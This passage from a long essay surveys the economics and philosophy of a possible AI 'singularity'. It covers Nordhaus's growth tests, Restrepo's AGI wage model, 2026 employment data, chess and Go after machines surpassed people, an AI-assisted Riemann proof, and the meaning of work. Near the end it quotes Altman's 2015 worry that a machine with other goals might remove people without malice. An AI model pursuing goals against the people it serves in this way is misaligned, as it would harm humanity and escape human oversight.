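The economist William Nordhaus circulated the best-known attempt in 2015 and published the final version in 2021. In a revised draft, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), he dated the singularity to when economic growth passes 20% a year.

Faster computers alone would not achieve this, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and computing cannot replace goods such as food. Quiggin's knife-edge depended on how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper, whereas Nordhaus's depends on how easily producers can substitute computing for other inputs, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. The threshold is again 1. If the elasticity is above 1, computing takes a growing share of costs, and because it helps to produce more of itself, growth keeps accelerating. If it is below 1, growth slows towards the growth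 rate of whatever is scarce, such as labour.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about seventy years. Nearly all income eventually went to capital, and human work became a negligible part of the economy, but wages were rising by 200% a year in year eighty.

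He then listed what the statistics should show if such a singularity were approaching, and checked American data, mostly up to about 2014.

| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
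| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Computers and software become a larger part of all capital | Slow rise | Weakly positive |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | No broad surge in industries that use the technology | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. When he extended the two positive trends, they took about a century or more to reach the level at which growth took off in his simulation.

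The tests are better at detecting a singularity that has begun than at ruling out one that is coming. Extending a slow trend in a straight line is an odd way to date an event that consists of acceleration. One commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also thought that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data. His elasticity, like Quiggin's, is based on machines that needed people to run them. Nordhaus himself saw that machines that need no one are different, since output per pilot doubles when an airline cuts the crew from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when it cuts from one to none.

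### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly version, *Tracking the economic singularity*. As of 1 July 2026, the lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Growth in output and productivity was among the neutral ones, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

The lab gave its two strong ratings to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets. These ratings are weaker than they sound because the lab compares recent figures with their level around 2010, so an indicator can score highly just by continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, arguing that the ratio may fall once machines can run production themselves, because each unit of capital could produce more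 and more. If that is right, one of his three negative results was not evidence against a singularity.

Economists disagree about how much American productivity grew in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson estimated about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to Fortune (2026). The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gave an estimate of 1.9%, just below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the gains seem to come more from firms shedding workers they had kept since the pandemic than from technology. Even the highest figure is far below 20% growth, though one good year could be either the start of a boom or an ordinary recovery.

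### Whatever cannot be automated

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth might stay ordinary even if AI did most work, because output depends on many different tasks and more of one is a poor replacement for another. Automation makes some tasks cheap, so people spend a growing share of their money on the rest. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. If machines instantly did nine tenths of the work on a house, the house would take a tenth as long to build, and improving those machines further would not make it any quicker.

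The effect on workers depends on whether machines replace human work or require it. Suppose people and machines are perfect substitutes and start out producing equal amounts, and machine output doubles every year. If people keep producing 100 units a year, machines will produce 102,400 a year after ten years, and the human share will have fallen from half to about 0.1%, even though people produce as much as before.

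Suppose that every product needs a fixed amount of human work and a fixed amount of machine work. The two cost the same at first, but the price of machine work halves every year while wages stay the same. After ten years, human work makes up nearly the whole cost of the product.

| Years | Human share if machines can replace people | Human share if every product needs both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
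| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The same improvement in machines can therefore push the labour share, the part of all income paid for human work, towards zero or towards 100%. The favourable outcome requires at least one essential task that machines cannot do at any price. It also requires that wages hold up, but they might fall if everyone who lost another job competed for the remaining work.

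### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that machines will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do every kind of useful work with enough computing. He also assumes that computing keeps growing without limit. Replacing a person may take an enormous amount of computing, so AGI makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile.

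Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only when the amount of that work increases or its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning people value it but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and design, and admits that academic economics may belong there too.

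Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one of these essential jobs, it would hold back everything else as computing grew, so it would be worth using some of the new computing for that job. Supplementary work doesn't hold anything else back, so some of it may still be done only by people.

In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

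Y = A(Q + Σ cᵢHᵢ),

where Q is the amount of computing, Hᵢ is the number of people with skill i, cᵢ is the computing needed to replace one of them, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers now add to output separately. Before AGI they needed each other, so more computing made workers more valuable. Now it just makes the total larger.

A worker with skill i earns A·cᵢ, the value of the computing she saves. If replacing a bookkeeper takes $30 of computing an hour, her wage is $30 an hour. An employer would not pay more, and competition between employers keeps them from paying less. If engineers halved the computing needed for her job but no other, her wage would fall to about $15. People in supplementary work that employers have not automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise employers would automate that work too.

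In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income is Σ cᵢHᵢ / (Q + Σ cᵢHᵢ), where Q is the total power of computers and Σ cᵢHᵢ is the computing power needed to replace human work. The share tends to zero as Q grows, but how soon depends on hardware. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ calculations a second for all current computers and at least 10¹⁵ for a brain. Eight billion brains would then have thousands of times the power of all the computers, so if AGI arrived on that hardware and needed as much computing as a brain does, nearly all income would still go to people. He puts the possible long-run total for computers as high as 10⁵⁴ calculations a second, which would make labour's share negligible.

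Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. They could always move to a "no-AGI zone" and produce things the old way, so an efficient market could not pay them less in total than they would earn there. But an individual with a rare skill could lose the extra pay that came from its rarity, and if progress depends on sudden advances in algorithms, such losses could come without warning.

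The argument also assumes that only computing and labour are scarce. A no-AGI zone would need land, and if companies wanted that land for power stations, the zone would have to match their price. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but replies that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people taken together, but a tenant who owns her labour and no land loses when rents rise.

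Restrepo also works out what happens if AI does science. Output then grows at g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of computing and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If computing grows 30% a year and β is 3, the economy grows 40% a year. That is twice the rate Nordhaus required, but it is constant, so there is no mathematical singularity. In this model, people could lose their economic relevance without runaway growth. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. If a richer economy built chip factories faster, computing would grow faster too, and that kind of feedback loop produced the runaway growth in Nordhaus's simulation.

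In their published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praised Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and called his predictions striking. The predictions depend on abundant computing as well as AGI, and they describe a distant limit without a date. A 2026 model from the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, covers the years to 2030. According to The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026), American workers now receive about 60% of output. In 2030 they would receive 59.4% in the institute's mildest scenario and 45.2% of a $44.4 trillion economy in its most extreme one. Even in the extreme scenario, with 17.9% of white-collar workers unemployed, workers' total pay would be about $20 trillion, more than today before adjusting for inflation.

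### Trade without a living wage

Some economists answer these fears with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals, while a woman can draft one contract or cook two meals. The machine's owner gives up five contracts for each meal the machine cooks, while the woman gives up only half a contract for each meal she cooks. If she cooks and swaps each meal for three contracts, she gets six contracts for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gets each meal for three contracts instead of five.

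The principle guarantees that both sides can gain, but not how much. Her hour of cooking saves six minutes of machine time. If the machine costs $20 an hour to run, nobody will pay her more than $2 for that hour. If the machine's cost falls to $2 an hour, the most she can earn is 20 cents. Goods that machines make almost unaided get cheaper at the same rate, so she can still afford as many of them, but her rent may not fall. If her room costs $10 a day, each day's rent would take fifty hours of work, so her wages couldn't cover it.

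Horses were in a similar position when tractors arrived. They could still haul loads, but the work was often worth less than their feed and stabling. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. People are better placed than horses because they can own property and vote, not because of comparative advantage.

The principle doesn't guarantee people any particular job either. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods, and its costs set their prices. In the example, machines would also cook, and the woman would compete with them.

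Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the idea that a superintelligence would trade with people even if we were like ants to it, because it would have better uses for its own time. But people don't hire ants to clear crumbs from their kitchens, because we can't explain the job to them or keep them out of the sugar. The models leave out the cost of giving instructions and checking the results. For a system that thinks thousands of times faster than its human colleague, that cost could exceed the value of the human's work, making the human not worth hiring at any positive wage.

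### The missing jobs of 2026

None of the models describes the present, in which AI still cannot do every job, but early signs might already be visible. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, counts Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners.

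About 31.9 million people had white-collar jobs, against a predicted 33.4 million. This gap would disappear if the true trend since 2019 were roughly two thirds of a percentage point a year lower than assumed. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. AI also fits the timing poorly, because the decline started long before AI threatened widespread job losses, as Axios noted in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

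Other evidence does suggest that AI has begun to reduce hiring. Economists at Anthropic interviewed staff at 58 American companies, and Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that two thirds of them were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Only two had eliminated a job entirely and dismissed someone because of automation. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so they probably use AI more than most. Nine had cut back on outside contractors, and one finance company had stopped using well over a hundred contractors abroad. American employment figures would not include those losses, so the national data could understate the effect.

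Young workers may be the most affected. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-Level Jobs* cites a World Economic Forum report in which employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen 16% since late 2022. But according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada found that the hiring rate for workers under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could most easily replace them. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs.

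Several broader studies have found little or no effect on employment. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In a large US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed their total employment over six months, while 2.3% said AI had raised it and 2.0% said AI had lowered it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, sums this up as "so far, so good". However, only about 18% of businesses were using AI, and the survey could miss the effect that the Anthropic interviews describe, because a company that decided not to fill a new post might well have answered "no change".

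In Restrepo's model, people could keep their jobs while the falling cost of replacing them held down their pay, so wages need to be examined as well as jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found slower real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most, but no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among the lowest earners, who also had unusual pay rises during the pandemic, so AI may not be the whole explanation.

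The evidence supports a modest effect on hiring in some office jobs, though its size is quite uncertain. It doesn't support the claim that the economy can already do without people, since employers outside the white-collar sector were still adding millions of jobs. It also can't rule out much larger effects from AI that could do whole jobs, because most businesses had not yet adopted even weaker AI.

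### Income without wages

If machines did nearly all the work, people would need another income. Restrepo suggests a universal payment, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. There would be enough money for this, since in the example where machine work doubles every year, total output grows more than 500-fold in ten years. Everyone would be very rich if they owned equal shares of the machines, but if one person in a hundred owned them all, the other ninety-nine would have only their old wages.

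Neither kind of income would keep its recipients economically relevant, because nobody would need their work. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in the world of his model "we would not be missed". People would still matter as customers, because companies would produce what people wanted to buy. That would give people some control, but only over what money can buy.

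Owning assets gives people more control than receiving a payment. An owner can vote her shares, sell them or refuse to sell her land, while someone who lives on a payment depends on whoever sets the amount. Alaska, for example, pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend to about half of what the formula would have paid, although the fund belongs to the state's people. Shares in a person's own name would be harder to take away, but governments can tax them and people who need cash can sell them, so equal ownership might not stay equal for long. People living on either kind of income would also have lost the power to strike.

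Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Such jobs might give people a purpose as well as an income, but they would preserve people's economic relevance only if someone needed the work. An old man who would rather have a human carer than a machine needs her, even if the state pays her wages. But if the state pays a clerk to repeat what a machine has already done, her wage is in effect a cash transfer that requires her to turn up at an office.

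## 2016 onwards: people in fields where machines do better

Chess and Go are small tests of the endpoint reading, because machines surpassed people at both games years ago and we can see what the players did next. Crowds still follow chess grandmasters' games, even though a phone can play better than any of them. In 2026 mathematics began to look like a third case.

### Chess after the machines won

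Vinge suggested in 1993 that chess tournaments should admit teams of people and computers. Programs could already beat almost every human player, and he wondered how a person might use that power "to get something even better". Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, played in the first such contest between top players in 1998. Eight online tournaments from 2005 to 2008 let people use any programs they liked. Players called the teams centaurs, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

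For a while, human partners seem to have helped chess computers. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate 850 performances by centaurs (teams of humans and computers) and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for agreeing with the program's choice of move, but did slightly worse than the computers on the size of their mistakes.

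The human's role on these teams was also narrow. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person mostly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Then the programs became so strong that this no longer helped. Later, programs with very different methods made the choice worthwhile again, but by then another program was making it. This is discouraging for people who expect to keep a job supervising AI, because here the supervising was automated too.

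Centaurs still compete in correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move. Edwards (2023), who had just won the world title, said the machines were "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves". He described a strong move that people and computers had both missed because it seemed to lose a piece. People may still find such moves, but they rarely affect the result. If we leave out the games of one player, who lost 13, only 4 of the remaining 120 games in Edwards's final had a winner. According to a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, the next final had 126 draws and no wins. Chess is probably a draw when both sides play well, so the draws don't prove that the people added nothing, but they do suggest that there was very little left to add.

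Ordinary chess between people has done much better. Wilkenfeld describes the chess world watching Magnus Carlsen defend his title in London in 2018 while the programs, "the game's real elite", played their own tournaments online. Defector reported that Gukesh Dommaraju won the title in 2024, at 18, along with $1.35 million, after his opponent blundered in a final game that had been heading for a draw. No good program would have made that mistake. The audience had come to see two people under pressure, and the existence of stronger programs did not spoil the match.

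But machines changed how people play chess. Players now prepare their openings with programs and make fewer errors, so fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches had a winner, according to The Spectator Australia. Carlsen gave up the title after his 2021 defence, citing a lack of motivation. TechSpot reports that he now promotes a form of chess with random starting positions, which make memorised computer analysis largely useless. Chess players could respond this way because they decide what counts as chess.

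Elite chess players have also kept improving. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that their quality rose fairly steadily over four decades. The youngest top players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet reached their homes. The newest programs, which use neural networks, have so far made no significant difference to the best players. Children who train with chess programs can evidently learn very fast, even if they will never beat them. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and nobody beat that record for over three decades. By 2002 it stood at 12 years and 7 months.

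### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee said at the time that it had made him question human creativity and realise that he "must study Go more". He retired in November 2019, aged 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. He later told the *New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game. Lee had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

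No person has ever had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025). AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Someone who plays to be the best at Go has lost that goal for good, but people can still aim to beat other people or to understand the game.

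Most professionals carried on, and they got better. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after both. The player's move scored 100 minus the difference, so a move that gave a 52% chance when KataGo's gave 55% scored 97.

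The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose quickly after 2016. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence new to the records. These new moves began to come earlier, and their quality improved more than that of other moves. The table shows average quality in percentage points relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI, adjusted for differences between players and stages of the game.

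| Period | Ordinary moves | First new move of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman AI | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Players used to lose about 0.6 points when they tried something new, and afterwards they lost about 0.1. The gain on each ordinary move was small, but such gains add up over the first sixty moves of a game, thirty by each player, which the researchers examined. If every move improved by 0.6 points, a player would save about 18 points in that stretch, though an opponent who had improved as much would cancel the advantage.

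The players seem to have learned something about how to judge a position, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and nobody could have memorised what to do there, because 99% of games had left every recorded sequence by move 21.

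It is harder to show that AI caused the improvement, because the study compares two periods and other things also changed between them. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

The change in style was smaller than many players expected. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie, then the world number one, as saying after he lost to AlphaGo in 2017 that not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". Beheim examined the opening moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. The main families of openings are still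 the ones people settled on during the twentieth century. Programs that learned without any human games arrived at much the same openings, so Ke Jie was too harsh. People had already worked out a good part of how to open a game, though they are unlikely to be the ones who work out the rest.

Beheim also reports that Lee's defeat made Go more popular. People did not abandon chess or Go once machines had mastered them. Lee's retirement is evidence of a different kind of loss, which popularity figures don't measure.

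### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics changed faster than either game. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) compared AI to an early-career graduate student. It quoted Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Hairer considered the subject "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude.

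Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann Hypothesis since he was a student, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to settle an easier, related problem. The method relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a series of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how many the proof needed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits Claude with the crucial steps.

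The human contribution shrank as the work went on. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted by Mint's *Who is Levent Alpöge?*. In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had based his account of them on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he had some reason to be generous to it, but mathematicians rarely volunteer that they don't understand their own proof.

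At first, nobody else understood it either. The written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, which would take nearly fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day. Alpöge instead released 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and two groups confirmed the result the next day. A version with 76,000 lines followed within a week. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but people still had to check that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Their role was modest compared with finding the proof, but essential, because a proof of the wrong statement would have been useless.

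Many mathematicians see the collaboration as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could alone. The history of centaur chess makes that name less reassuring than they probably intend. Alpöge chose the problem and supplied an important early idea, which is far more than choosing between two programs. Even so, we cannot infer from one collaboration how long people will have such ideas to contribute.

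### Whether mathematicians become obsolete

In October the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman wrote in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that many younger mathematicians doubted whether the career was still worth pursuing. On 6 October OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated results. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said that the release had "annihilated" his field, and warned that young researchers would suffer especially. These are impressions rather than counts, and they don't show that anyone had lost a career. However, they date from before the Riemann proof.

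Established mathematicians have more reason to be cheerful. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool "for me personally, at this stage in my career". He has used it to prove theorems, write software and proofread exams, but he is also concerned about protecting what could be irreversibly destroyed. The problem is more immediate for a student who hoped to get a first job by proving the kind of theorem Baker can now prove with AI.

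Klainerman expects the profession to survive. He argues that the fear comes from misunderstanding what mathematics is for. A proof establishes that something is true, but mathematicians also want to know why, and to find ideas that lead to further discoveries. For example, in the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained the result through the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra.

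By that standard, a 250,000-page draft that its human author can't fully explain leaves much work to do. Klainerman has the same problem with his own research on the stability of black holes, where the complete proof is well over two thousand pages long. He thinks no goal is more important than finding a shorter proof that reveals the essential mechanisms. He would be glad to let AI produce proofs while he looked for the concepts behind them.

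This protects mathematicians only if machines can't find the concepts too. Klainerman doubts that they can, because developers train AI towards goals that people have set, such as predicting the next word. He asks what goal would have led such a system to calculus or quantum mechanics. But natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, and humans discovered calculus anyway. Klainerman could answer with his belief that human minds have access to a reality beyond the physical world, but readers who don't share that belief have little reason to accept that machines are limited in this way. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proving theorems. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises the young, though that doesn't make it wrong.

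Even if Klainerman is right, the remaining work may need far fewer people. Most mathematicians spend their careers proving modest results about questions that others have raised. Klainerman points out that doctoral students learn by understanding and extending other people's work, and that they can now ask AI to do much of that work for them. If they never learn to judge which questions matter, nobody will be ready to replace the mathematicians who can.

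### What games cannot show

People play and watch chess because they enjoy it, and a stronger machine does not take that away. A medical researcher may enjoy her work just as much, but patients want a cure and won't mind whether a person or a machine finds it. Tournament organisers ban computer help because it would ruin the contest, but a cancer research charity would have no good reason to ban it.

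Mathematics is somewhere in between, since many people do it for pleasure and its results are also useful. Mathematicians could carry on as chess players do, working for pleasure on problems that machines have already solved. But this would be a poor substitute for those who wanted to discover something nobody knew, because a theorem, unlike a chess game, is new only the first time someone proves it.

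Games also provide little evidence about human control of machines. People write the rules of chess, decide who may enter, and can switch the programs off and lose only their analysis. The programs don't compete with players for prize money or venues, and Gukesh's title did not determine whether his country kept its elections or his family had enough to eat. The endpoint reading concerns a world where machines might also write the rules, so the survival of chess is only weak evidence against it. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that people can find an activity worthwhile while knowing that a machine does it better.

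### A life that nobody needs

Two philosophers have asked whether a whole life could be like that. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that most paid work is bad for the people who do it, so they should welcome its end. But he worries that if machines also make the discoveries and relieve the suffering, what people do will have little connection with whether the world goes well.

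Danaher considers two responses. People could become cyborgs and try to keep up with the machines, an option that resembles Kurzweil's merger. Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave running the world to machines and devote themselves to games, broadly defined. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk up to the hole and drop the ball in, but she accepts rules that make it difficult because she wants the difficulty. Such a life could still include skill, friendship and real achievement. It is "virtual" because people have created the stakes themselves, so it needn't involve headsets.

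The chess world is reasonably good evidence for Danaher's proposal, but Lee Sedol's experience is a reason for caution. He had a game, extraordinary skill at it and an audience, and after a while they were not enough for him. Under the proposal, the players would also deliberately give up control. They would depend on whoever, or whatever, ran the serious part of the world, and if it went wrong they would no longer know how to run it themselves.

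Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a "solved world" where technology is as good as it can get and society is well governed. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, where nobody needs to work for pay but people still have plenty to do, from deep redundancy, where even leisure loses its practical point. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brain. A robot might even comfort a baby better than its parents can.

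Bostrom offers five lines of defence. The first is pleasure, which could be far greater than it is today. The second is experiences worth taking pleasure in, such as the appreciation of beauty, so that people would not merely be drugged. Third, people could do things for their own sake. Fourth, they could set themselves artificial goals, as players do, which would give them reasons to make an effort. Fifth, some purposes would survive because of ties to other people and to traditions. For example, a woman who wants her father at her wedding would not accept a robot in his place, even if it danced better.

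The last defence seems the strongest to me because it doesn't depend on pretending that something matters. The father really is needed as long as his daughter wants him there, however much robots improve. But she might stop wanting him. If machines became better company than people, as they already are for some lonely users, demand for fathers and friends could shrink along with demand for bookkeepers.

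### Whether contribution matters

Many people will feel that this leaves out the main thing, being useful to others. Danaher could offer a simulated disease to a scientist who has spent twenty years looking for a malaria vaccine. It could be just as hard to defeat, and she could have the same colleagues and feel the same thrill when the answer came. She would probably reply that she wanted to save children, and that working in the simulation would not save any.

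The objection is correct that she would lose something, but that doesn't mean the world would be worse. The children would be safe, and nobody thinks we should keep malaria going to give scientists a purpose. She might grieve for her vocation and still be glad that a machine had found the vaccine. A person who would rather the children waited for her to find it is wrongly putting her own importance above theirs.

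People can also contribute without being irreplaceable. A nurse helps her patients even if another nurse could take her place tomorrow. The same could be true of someone who did work that a machine would otherwise have done, but only if she did it about as well. If she missed an infection that the machine would have caught, her wish to contribute has harmed the patient. In a world of superhuman machines, people could therefore be useful mainly where others want a person for the job.

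Gregory Conti, a colleague of Klainerman's, fears that AI will destroy the opportunities through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation. Klainerman describes this as a worry about losing reasons to strive, which money could not replace. He answers that every solved problem reveals new ones, and that free time could go to family, friendship, learning and public service. The first answer assumes that people, rather than machines, will work on the new problems. The second is better, because few people choose their friends for being the best available, and many people have retired happily. But most retired people spent decades being useful first, and many are still useful to their grandchildren. We know much less about how people would fare if nobody had ever needed them.

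### What "superhuman" leaves out

All of this assumes that being worse than a machine at a task makes a person less important in some way. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the word "superhuman" encourages that mistake. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She argues that a system would be more than human only if it had the most important human qualities to a greater degree than we do. In her view, people who use the word for speed and accuracy lose sight of everything else and come to value human agency less.

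Some of what Vallor wrote in May 2024 about the limits of AI is out of date. She was also more certain than anyone can be that AI systems feel nothing. But her main point doesn't depend on how capable they are. For example, people don't conclude that a phone has a better life than Gukesh because it plays better chess.

Vallor's argument is less useful for the problem of controlling machines. A machine could run an economy or win a war without empathy or self-reflection, and would be more frightening for lacking them. She agrees that powerful and unreliable systems need much better governance, and objects only to calling them superhuman. Even if that word misrepresents human worth, it may still be a fair warning about the harm machines can do to people.

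The Catholic Church reaches a similar view of human worth from religious premises. It teaches that people have dignity because God created them in his image, so they can't lose it by being ill, unemployed or less intelligent than something else. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Non-believers can accept much of this too, since most people already reject the idea that a less able person's life counts for less.

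Catholic World News reported that on 30 October the pope told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His concern has some basis in company law, because a company is a legal person and its owners can often avoid paying for the harm it does. If an AI were a legal person, its developer might shift blame to it in the same way. The argument would be weaker against protections for machines that turned out to be conscious, because a ban on cruelty to them need not excuse anyone from responsibility. People already protect animals without letting owners shift blame to them.

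Dignity gives people a claim to good treatment, but somebody has to honour it. The slaves of earlier centuries had as much dignity as their owners and were still not free. The pope seems to recognise this, since he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He added that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

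## 2017 onwards: claims that the singularity has already begun

Nearly everyone who wrote about the singularity, from von Neumann to Kurzweil, placed it in the future. In July 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said that it had already begun. Altman had come to this view over about ten years, and what he meant by the singularity changed during that time.

### From a warning to a gentle curve

Altman began as a pessimist. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, written before he helped to found OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine with other goals might remove people without malice, as people wash bacteria off their hands. Progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", he wrote, but he added in brackets that it might be so gradual that people would barely notice.

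Two years later, in *The Merge* (2017), gradual change had become Altman's main view. He suggested that people in Silicon Valley had stopped saying "singularity" because it had begun to feel uncomfortably real, and because the word implied a single moment, while the joining of people and machines looked like a slow process. He believed this process had begun a few years earlier. As evidence, he said that phones controlled what people did, social media feeds controlled how they felt and search engines controlled what they thought.

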